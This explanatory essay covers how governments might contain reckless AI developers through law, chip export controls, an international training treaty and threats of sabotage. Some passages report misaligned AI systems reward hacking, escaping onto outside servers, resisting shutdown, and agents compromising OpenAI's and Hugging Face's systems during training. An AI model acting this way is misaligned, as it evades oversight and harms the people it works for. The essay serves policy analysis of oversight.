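# Preventive and reactive containment of reckless AI developers

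## What it means to contain a reckless AI developer

Containing an AI developer means keeping its project from harming people outside it. Governments can try to do this before a system goes wrong, by passing laws, withholding the specialised chips the work needs, or threatening sabotage, or afterwards, by shutting the system down. AI researchers sometimes use "containment" more narrowly to mean confining a program to a closed computer, which is only one of the available methods.

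Containment is needed because one developer's precautions don't stop another from taking risks. Suppose four of five leading laboratories test their systems thoroughly and hold back any they cannot control, but the fifth does neither. Everyone else is still exposed to the risk from the fifth, and the other four come under pressure to follow it. As Rodriguez (2026) describes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, rivals can use every week that one company holds back to release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI allowed for such pressure in 2025 by adding a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

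### Developers, systems and chips

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Lawmakers need a measurable criterion, so California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses compute, which is the computing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is a proxy for capability and becomes less accurate over time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A project well below a fixed threshold may therefore eventually match the capability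 of systems that once required compute above it.

A reckless developer handles a powerful AI system in ways that careful, informed outsiders would judge unacceptably risky. It may do so from haste, disbelief in the danger or indifference to it, and it need not wish anyone harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) similarly lists "incautious" actors alongside malicious ones among those who could cause a catastrophe. This definition is imprecise because informed outsiders disagree, sometimes widely, about how dangerous a given system is. A developer could also comply fully with the law and still be reckless. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that SB 53 requires a developer to describe its safety practices and follow them, but sets no minimum standard for those practices.

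In this debate, outsiders most fear that such a developer will build a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. This can happen by accident. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for behaving as its trainers want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the reward is only a proxy for what people want, that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it, and that trainers can see what a system does but largely not why. Punishing bad behaviour does not reliably stop it. Christiano (2026) writes in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that systems penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A misaligned system could harm people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance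 by using up resources they need.

The last term is model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the system. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly available models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

### From the chip order to wide spread

Outsiders can step in at six stages of a dangerous project: when the developer buys chips, during training, during use inside the company, at release, after the system escapes to other computers, and after it has spread widely. A hypothetical company, Calder, illustrates how these stages differ. It is a well-funded newcomer whose founders think talk of misaligned AI is mostly marketing. They intend to build a system that can do AI research unaided.

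Calder first orders 25,000 chips. No dangerous system exists yet, so a government has only hardware to control, which is bulky and comes from a handful of factories. Blocking the sale would be preventive action because it would stop a dangerous system from being built, before the danger is imminent or certain. The evidence at this point is thin. Calder might run out of money, or its method might not work. The government would then have acted on a false alarm by blocking a project that would have done no great harm.

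Calder next plans a training run of seven months. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the whole cluster performs 10^19 a second, and the run passes California's threshold after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. An order to stop in the first month would still be preventive, but the same order in the final week, from officials who expect the finished system to be dangerous, would be pre-emptive because it would respond to an imminent danger.

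Scholars of war have long distinguished prevention from pre-emption in this way. Writers on AI are less strict, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses both words for attacks on AI projects. The distinction is also harder to apply to a training run than to an army. Troops massing at a border give some idea of when an attack will come, but Barnett argues that nobody knows what capabilities an AI system will have before its developer has trained it. Pre-emption then depends on a guess about timing, and a government that waits until it is sure the final week has come may act too late.

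Calder finishes the training run and sets the system to work on its own research. Suppose the system is misaligned. Anything outsiders now do about it is reactive, even if nobody has noticed the misalignment, because the system is already running. The physical task has also changed. By Barnett's account, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Sealing Calder's main data centre would have ended the training run, but it would not end the use of a system that could run in a back room. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because controls on running one would have to be more invasive than controls on training. Barnett reaches the same conclusion. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,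 a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, but this part of the argument depends on the gap in chip numbers, not on the institute's wider views.

If Calder releases the model by selling access through its own servers, the weights stay on those servers and a court can order the company to withdraw the service. If Calder publishes the weights, thousands of people may download them, and a court order to Calder cannot recover those copies.

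The system might also escape, meaning that it is misaligned and runs on computers its developer does not control. Calder's system might copy its own weights to rented servers, or an employee might carry them out. At first there may be only one copy, in a place investigators can find. If the system spreads widely, there will be copies on many machines in many countries, and some of the machines' owners will not know what they are hosting. Barnett thinks that stopping a dangerous system "could prove extraordinarily difficult" if it could find computers for itself and adapt to attempts to shut it down.

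A project does not have to pass through these stages in order. If a developer publishes the weights, the system can spread widely within a day, and thieves can take a system before the company releases it. A misaligned system can also be running before training ends, because in reinforcement learning the system acts (writes code, uses tools, attacks practice targets) while the trainers score the results. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and parts of Hugging Face's during internal training and testing. Reactive containment can therefore begin as early as training.

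Acting early risks more false alarms, but waiting may leave no chance to try again because some harms from AI could be irreversible (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

### Who stands behind the project

So far Calder has been a company under the law of the government that wants to stop it. That government can demand documents, send inspectors, obtain a court order and prosecute the directors. If Calder were instead in a rival state and funded by it, the court order would have no force, the state might have its own chip factories, and an attack on the data centre would be an attack on the state. A third possibility is a non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation. Such a group is unlikely to train a frontier system itself, because it could hardly assemble 25,000 chips unnoticed, but it could run a copy of somebody else's. In that case the chip order and the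 training run may never happen, and the danger begins when weights leak or a developer publishes them.

A measure that works on one of these targets can fail on another because each measure depends on conditions that not every target meets. A fine depends on the developer having assets that courts can reach. Refusing to sell chips works on a buyer with no other supplier, which describes a newcomer or a terrorist cell better than a large industrial state. A threat of retaliation works on a government with an economy to lose but has little effect on a group in hiding. Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy on this last difference. They would restrain superpowers through their intentions and "rogue actors" through their capabilities, because they consider rogue actors less predictable. Their rogue actors include small pariah states as well as terrorists, so they sort by predictability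 more than by who owns the project. Measures can also work against each other. Barnett and Scher point out that a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects largely requires security strong enough to keep non-state groups from obtaining the weights but weak enough for rival states to see inside the projects and disrupt them. A government that tightened security at Calder against thieves could make it harder for a rival to check that Calder was doing nothing alarming.

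### Stopping a project and deterring its owner

Prevention in the strict sense works regardless of what the owner wants. Calder's founders can't start a training run without chips, however determined they are. Deterrence depends on the owner's decision, because the founders could start a run but choose not to. They will only be deterred if they know about the threat, believe it, and care about the consequence.

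Strategists divide deterrence into two forms. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes them using the work of the scholars John Mearsheimer and Michael Mazarr. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm an adversary that goes ahead, while deterrence by denial persuades it that going ahead will not achieve its goal. A government that promises to fine Calder into bankruptcy is relying on punishment. One that tells Calder it will cut the power to the data centre before any run can finish is relying on denial. If Calder starts anyway and the government cuts the power, deterrence has failed and the government is now using prevention. Hendrycks and colleagues propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which states refrain from bids for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage any such bid. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, with some punishment added where a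 state threatens assets unrelated to AI.

Recklessness makes deterrence harder, and how much harder depends on its cause. Founders who do not believe in the danger will assume that a threat against "anyone who builds a dangerous system" is meant for someone else. To deter them, a threat has to depend on a condition they cannot dispute, such as passing a stated amount of compute without an inspection. A developer in a hurry may accept that the danger is real but fear a rival more. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in a race could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. A threat will deter people in that position only if its consequences seem worse to them than losing the race. After a system escapes, deterring its owner is no longer enough, because Calder's directors could agree to every demand while copies of their system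 kept running elsewhere.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a court halts Calder's training run halfway, after 105 days. The cluster has performed about 9 × 10^25 operations, slightly less than California's threshold. Calder probably still counts as a frontier developer, because the law covers entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The system Calder planned does not exist, and on that view the court has acted preventively.

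Halting a training run leaves copies of the system behind. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at a given moment, throughout training, and they hold working copies on many chips at once. Somebody could run a checkpoint from day 105, though it would be weaker than the system Calder wanted, and Calder could resume training from it as soon as the order lapsed. Deleting the checkpoints would be of limited help because, as Barnett stresses, nobody yet knows how to verify deletion. A developer that had erased every copy could not prove it to a suspicious foreign government. The halt is preventive if the half-trained system is harmless, and it stays effective only while the court can keep the checkpoints away from a large supply of chips. If the half-trained system was already breaking out of its test environment, the halt is a reaction to a misaligned system, and the surviving checkpoints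 are copies of that system. A halt can also do no more than delay training. In 2026, Rodriguez reports, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests.

The second case is a finished model that Calder uses only inside the company. Because it has no customers, some laws might treat it as undeployed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that obligations which begin when a product reaches the market can miss such a model, and that regulators get few outward signs that it exists. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use as an open question. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines over 20 legal texts and finds that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. A court could adopt that reading, but this is still some way from a regulator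 enforcing a duty. SB 53 is clearer. As Delaney and colleagues show, it expressly requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers.

Under the definitions above, whether a model has been released doesn't determine whether containment is preventive or reactive. If Calder's internal model is misaligned, outsiders can only react, because it is already running. If it is not misaligned but can do AI research, stopping its work may still be preventive containment of its successors. For this reason, Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophically dangerous one. A misaligned model may also have the most access when it is used internally. Delaney and colleagues list training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and model weights among the things that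 internal models and the staff who use them can often reach, and they warn that a misaligned model could corrupt the training of the next generation. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and Anthropic ran Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

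## Stopping a developer with law, chip controls and guarded model weights

A government can use ordinary law against a developer on its own territory, but most of the law now in force applies to models that already exist. Suppose Calder is an American company that buys its 25,000 chips at home. Export controls would not cover the sale, and Calder would need no licence to begin its seven-month training run. California's SB 53 would apply once training starts, but it sets no minimum safety standard.

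### Powers over a developer at home

The European Union has stronger powers, though they too can only be used once a model exists. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the versatile systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) says the office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Providers of the most advanced models must address several large-scale risks, including loss of control. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that officials can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. The heaviest measures are in *Article 93* of the law, published by the AI Act Service Desk, which allows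 the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can evaluate a model before its release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). However, its powers to restrict or withdraw a model apply to supply. Under the Act, making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). If Calder trained its system in Texas and used it only for its own research, the Commission would have no European sales to stop.

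Fines would do little to deter Calder either. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a newcomer with almost no turnover would face a maximum of €15 million. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 25,000 chips would cost around $780 million, and the maximum fine would add about 2% to Calder's hardware bill.

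So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding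 duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and who want the EU to be able to check such claims, for instance about how much compute a company has used.

Politics may slow the Commission further. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an official who promised "constructive dialogue" with providers, and recounts President Trump's threat of heavy consequences for the EU over fines on American companies. Campaigners told Soares that the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years. Four months in, the Commission's power to withdraw a dangerous model remains largely untested.

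American law is more fragmented. New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 extend state regulation of frontier developers beyond California, but Congress could override state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only less strict state AI laws. The new version would also add audits for projects in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, the kind of project Calder intends to run. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, has gone further and asked for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but that authority would apply only after training. The White House accord of September 2026, signed by six large technology companies,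 covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so signatories could ignore it without breaking the law, and Calder need not sign it.

Without a power to stop training, outsiders depend on the developer's own restraint. Some developers showed restraint in 2026. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and, after further incidents with its agents, announced a wider pause in September covering its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer. A frontier developer can therefore stop quickly when it wants to. But each company decided for itself which work to suspend and when to resume, and each acted only after its own systems had caused trouble. Founders who think the danger is mostly marketing would have seen no reason to pause. Restraint by one country's companies also gains limited time. *An International Agreement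 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

### Denying a developer its chips

Chip controls can take effect earlier than these laws, before any training begins. They are feasible because so few companies can make the hardware. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has around 90% of the market for the advanced processors inside them, and probably only two or three plants can run the production process that most AI chips need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that sits beside the processor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out these bottlenecks,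 concludes that governments could monitor the supply chain fairly easily and that nobody could easily copy it in secret. China is the main exception, because it is building its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips.

Export controls use this concentration to keep chips from foreign buyers. An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell a restricted chip to a Chinese customer, and the department can refuse it. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without special permission. Allied governments have to cooperate, since a Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy American chipmaking equipment may turn to Dutch or Japanese suppliers. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to restrict both sales and maintenance of such equipment (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize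 Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). Controls on equipment have a longer-lasting effect than controls on chips, because an AI chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can produce chips for many.

A licensing system denies chips only if officials refuse licences, and American officials have approved many. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, according to licensing records summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, enough for 35 clusters the size of Calder's. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, but this had little to do with Commerce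 refusing licences.

A developer can also train on chips it never imports. Chinese companies, for example, have rented time on restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address this gap. A revised version of another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would go further by permanently banning both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

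### Smuggling and location checks

Smugglers exploit the long chain between the chipmaker and the final user. Nvidia's chips go into servers, which may pass through several companies before they reach a data centre, and any of those companies can resell them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Los Angeles Times, *‘I need to be more careful’*, 2026). He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026) and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

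Estimates of the scale of smuggling are rough. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office has pointed to at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. That much money would buy about 25,000 H100s at their 2025 price, enough for Calder's whole cluster. The true number could be lower, because smugglers charge a premium and the deals may have included other equipment. It could also be much higher, since American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

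Nvidia has called the chip diversion that authorities and journalists have found "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has. That may be true, but it matters more for slowing China as a whole than for containing one reckless project, which needs only enough chips for its own training run. A few tens of thousands of smuggled chips could be enough for such a project, even if they were a trivial share of the country's total.

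Enforcement is slow compared with training. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, came under federal investigation over suspected smuggling, and Huang testified that he learned of the investigation "sometime in 2024". Nvidia stopped selling to the company in the summer of 2025, after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were obstructed. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, roughly two years after Huang learned of the investigation. Megaspeed says it complies with export rules, Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling, and the Justice Department is still investigating. In those two years, a developer with diverted chips could have completed about three seven-month training runs.

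Location checks would shorten the delay by showing when a chip has left its authorised site. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to locate exported chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes three ways to do this. Inspectors could visit the site, the company could swear a statement, or the chip could send its position whenever it connected to a network. A smuggler loses little by making a false statement, but a chip that reports from the wrong country or stops reporting gives investigators a reason to visit. MIT Technology Review considers the signal the hardest of the three to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest.

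In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they put nothing in writing and the company has not confirmed it. Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account more plausible. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that, days before Huang's testimony, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to run a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the 880,000 that Commerce had licensed for China alone.

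Congress had not settled the matter by early December. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). At the end of November, the leaders of the armed services committees were still negotiating a final text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The Chip Security Act's strength will depend on its wording. The version a House committee approved by 42 votes to none in March did not oblige companies to build in tracking or remote shut-off, and it let existing security practices count towards compliance, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Even a strict version would only locate a diverted chip, and investigators would then have to recover it from a country whose government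 might not help them. Foster plans to propose a stronger measure in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to confirm it held a valid licence before it could connect. Unlike export controls, this scheme could also apply to Calder at home, before it trained anything.

### An international limit on training

Export controls leave the country that imposes them free to train whatever it likes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a draft treaty that would also limit training in the United States and China, which would lead the coalition enforcing it. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Calder's cluster, at 10^19 operations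 a second, would reach the lower threshold in 17 minutes and the ban in 28 hours. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. MIRI's team set the ceiling this low to leave a margin for unpredicted capabilities and better algorithms.

The limits on operations depend on a limit on chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a facility declared to the coalition. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather such clusters, would update their registers every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The limit is 16 because an undeclared cluster of that size could hardly complete a prohibited run. Working at half their top speed, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach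 the prohibited level of 10^24. The rule would affect few private individuals, because few own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

Inside the declared facilities, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run in writing after checking its code against a list of permitted techniques. Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic would help them tell whether the operator was doing something else. They could also repeat a declared computation to see whether it gave the declared result. Inspectors could connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one, because with the methods of 2025, chips that are training a model together must exchange far more data than chips that are running one. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

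Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. The MIRI team thinks intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s from their size and power use. It is unsure whether they could find clusters of 1,000, and expects those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For these, the draft relies on sales records, whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and inspections at short notice. Chips that reliably enforce limits on their own use could eventually reduce the need for inspectors, but the team estimates that secure versions are two to five years away. If a country openly broke the rules, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project, so the country would also face the threat of sabotage.

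MIRI's team acknowledges that under its draft agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and people would go without benefits that more capable systems might bring. The team also concedes that governments do not yet have the will to sign, which is the draft's main weakness as a way of containing a reckless developer today. The agreement would constrain leading developers more than any other measure described here, but only if the two governments that host most of them accepted its limits. The team therefore proposes preparing the means to carry it out before governments are willing to sign. Barnett and Scher make a similar case for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development on demand. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt now should want humanity to have the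 option.

### Stolen and published weights

All these controls on training work only against a developer that has to train its own system. Somebody who steals another developer's weights, or downloads published ones, gets a trained system without needing the chips.

Running the system still takes chips, but a small cluster may be enough. Sixteen H100s, just few enough to escape declaration under MIRI's draft, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold the largest openly available models, which Barnett puts at about a terabyte. The draft is not meant to stop this. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above its training ceiling, many of them with published weights, and the MIRI team accepts that governments could not feasibly prevent people from using them.

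The draft would instead limit how far people could improve them, by banning further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations. That limit looks easier to evade than the main one. On the team's own assumptions about speed, a group with an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach it in about 73 days. Chip controls do more to restrict how many copies of a model can run at once. One copy of a stolen model might help a terrorist cell plan an attack, but replacing a company's research staff would take thousands of copies working at once, which requires a large supply of chips.

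For this reason Hendrycks and colleagues propose more than chip controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states. The nonproliferation part of their strategy begins with compute security, which treats AI chips somewhat as governments treat uranium. States would monitor shipments, keep inventories, verify that owners had really scrapped obsolete chips, and use location features to detect smuggling. Information security would protect the model weights. In their view, patching software is easier than stopping employees from stealing or leaking the weights, sometimes for ideological reasons, while still letting everyone else work. Finally, companies would train their models to refuse dangerous requests and would check who their customers are, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

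A refusal built into a model protects the public only while the developer controls access to the model, because someone with the weights can retrain it to comply. Good security at one company does not help if another publishes a model of similar ability, which Barnett and Scher expect to happen by default if governments continue to regulate lightly. Some critics also argue that a focus on nonproliferation leaves society less resilient to dangerous capabilities that spread anyway. The developer holding the weights may also be reckless itself. Calder might skimp on security for the same reasons that it skimps on testing, so its neighbours would have to worry about theft as well as Calder's own actions.

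### Better algorithms weaken the limits

Chip controls also become less effective as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years the same capability would need 27 times less compute, or 216 times less if efficiency improved sixfold each year. It is unclear from current estimates which rate is closer to the truth. Barnett's range is 3 to 60, so threefold is at the bottom and sixfold is still towards the lower end.

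Calder reached 10^26 operations in its first 116 days of training. Three years later, another developer would need far fewer chips of the same kind to match the resulting system in the same time.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Reduction after three years | Operations needed | Chips for a 116-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10^26 | 25,000 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 930 |
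| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 120 |

The MIRI team estimates that intelligence services could probably find the original cluster. They might or might not find one of 930 chips, and one of 120 would be close to the size at which the search becomes quite difficult. The treaty's thresholds would also become less effective. With sixfold progress a year, a run of 4.6 × 10^21 operations would after three years match one of 10^24 today. That is below the level at which monitoring begins, and 16 H100s could complete it in three and a half days. At the top of Barnett's range, the three-year reduction would be a factor of 216,000, and a single chip could repeat Calder's 116-day run in about two weeks. It is hard to believe that progress could continue at that rate for three years, but a shorter burst would still weaken the treaty. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,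 alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, and in an emergency the draft would let the head of its technical body lower them immediately for 30 days. But the limits would eventually reach ordinary consumer computers, which the MIRI team thinks nobody should monitor even if they could. So the draft would also ban research that makes frontier AI more efficient. The team admits that research bans are normally a bad idea, but considers this one necessary because limits on chips would otherwise fail over time. It is uncertain how well the ban could work, because an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. The team's main hope is that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect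 informants.

Better algorithms also help the leaders. A developer with 25,000 chips will remain well ahead of one with 930 if both use the same methods. Chip controls may therefore keep a follower behind the frontier for a long time without keeping it below any fixed level of capability. In a contest between states, the lead may matter most. But if a capability is dangerous in careless hands, the lead only gives others time to prepare before a follower reaches it.

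### Which developers these tools can reach

A terrorist group is the most vulnerable to these controls, because it depends on weights that others have trained. Good security keeps many of those weights from the group, and a shortage of chips limits what it can do with any that leak. A small state without chip factories can buy chips through intermediaries or rent them abroad, but both methods leave records with foreign companies, which the United States can put on the Entity List. Even slow enforcement may be enough against such a state, because it cannot make its own chips to replace what it loses.

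China is harder to restrict because its developers have domestic chips, the computing capacity already in the country, and whatever they can smuggle or rent. Controls can make a large training run there more expensive and perhaps delay it, but they are unlikely to prevent one that the government is determined to complete.

American developers are the hardest to stop, even though they include most of the companies at the frontier. Export controls do not apply to their purchases at home. The Netherlands or Taiwan could in principle put pressure on them, because their chip supply depends on ASML and TSMC, but at present Washington is the one pressuring its allies. The European Commission can shut a company out of the European market but cannot cut off its chips. Only the American government could stop such a company before training. It would need a legal power that Congress has not yet granted,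 and it would have to be willing to use that power against firms it regards as a national advantage. If it let the project go ahead, a rival government that feared the result would have to accept the risk, negotiate, or try to interfere with the project.

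## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government with no legal authority over a foreign developer may still be able to damage its project, and the threat alone might stop the project. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, relies on such threats. If the United States let Calder's training run go ahead, China would threaten to sabotage it. The United States would make the same threat against Chinese projects, so each government would hold its own developers back.

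### The standoff and its escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues focus mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate all others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or fail.

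In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider fully automated AI research the most likely route to superintelligence. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI systems assist people. Thousands of AI systems could work on designing their successors, which would design better ones in turn. This could cause a rapid rise in AI capability, known as an intelligence explosion. A lead of a few months could then become a gap that no rival could close.

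A rival's response would escalate in steps, starting with espionage, which governments already carry out. If a project looked threatening, the rival could then interfere with it covertly, for instance by degrading a training run. After that it could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against assets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that escalating in steps gives the target chances to back down and lets an attacker who is unsure what will work try milder measures first.

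Hendrycks and colleagues also propose ways to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that made them seem to be preparing to seek dominance. They would also accept inspections, eventually with the help of AI tools, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran consumer services.

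*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a plan but also claims that the AI superpowers are already in this position because their projects are easy to sabotage. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same authors wrote more cautiously that they expect MAIM to become the default as nations recognise the danger. The cautious version fits the evidence better. Abecassis asks why, if the logic already holds, nobody has seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, finds that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to think in these terms.

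A threat of sabotage works only if five conditions hold. The side making the threat must see the project as a danger to its survival, notice the project in time, and be able to disable it for long enough. The side running the project must believe that the other would attack, and must respond by holding back instead of hiding or fortifying the project.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) lists seven features that made MAD effective and argues that AI projects lack most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAD works by retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state would disrupt a project before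 it could do any harm. The table lists the seven features and applies that reply to each.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Equivalent for AI projects | Does MAIM need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable red line | Progress is gradual, with no single event | Yes, at least roughly |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge it | Yes |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI attacks may be hard to trace | No |
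| Weapons for retaliation survive a first strike | Unclear | No |
| Retaliation almost certainly gets through | Sabotage may fail | Yes |
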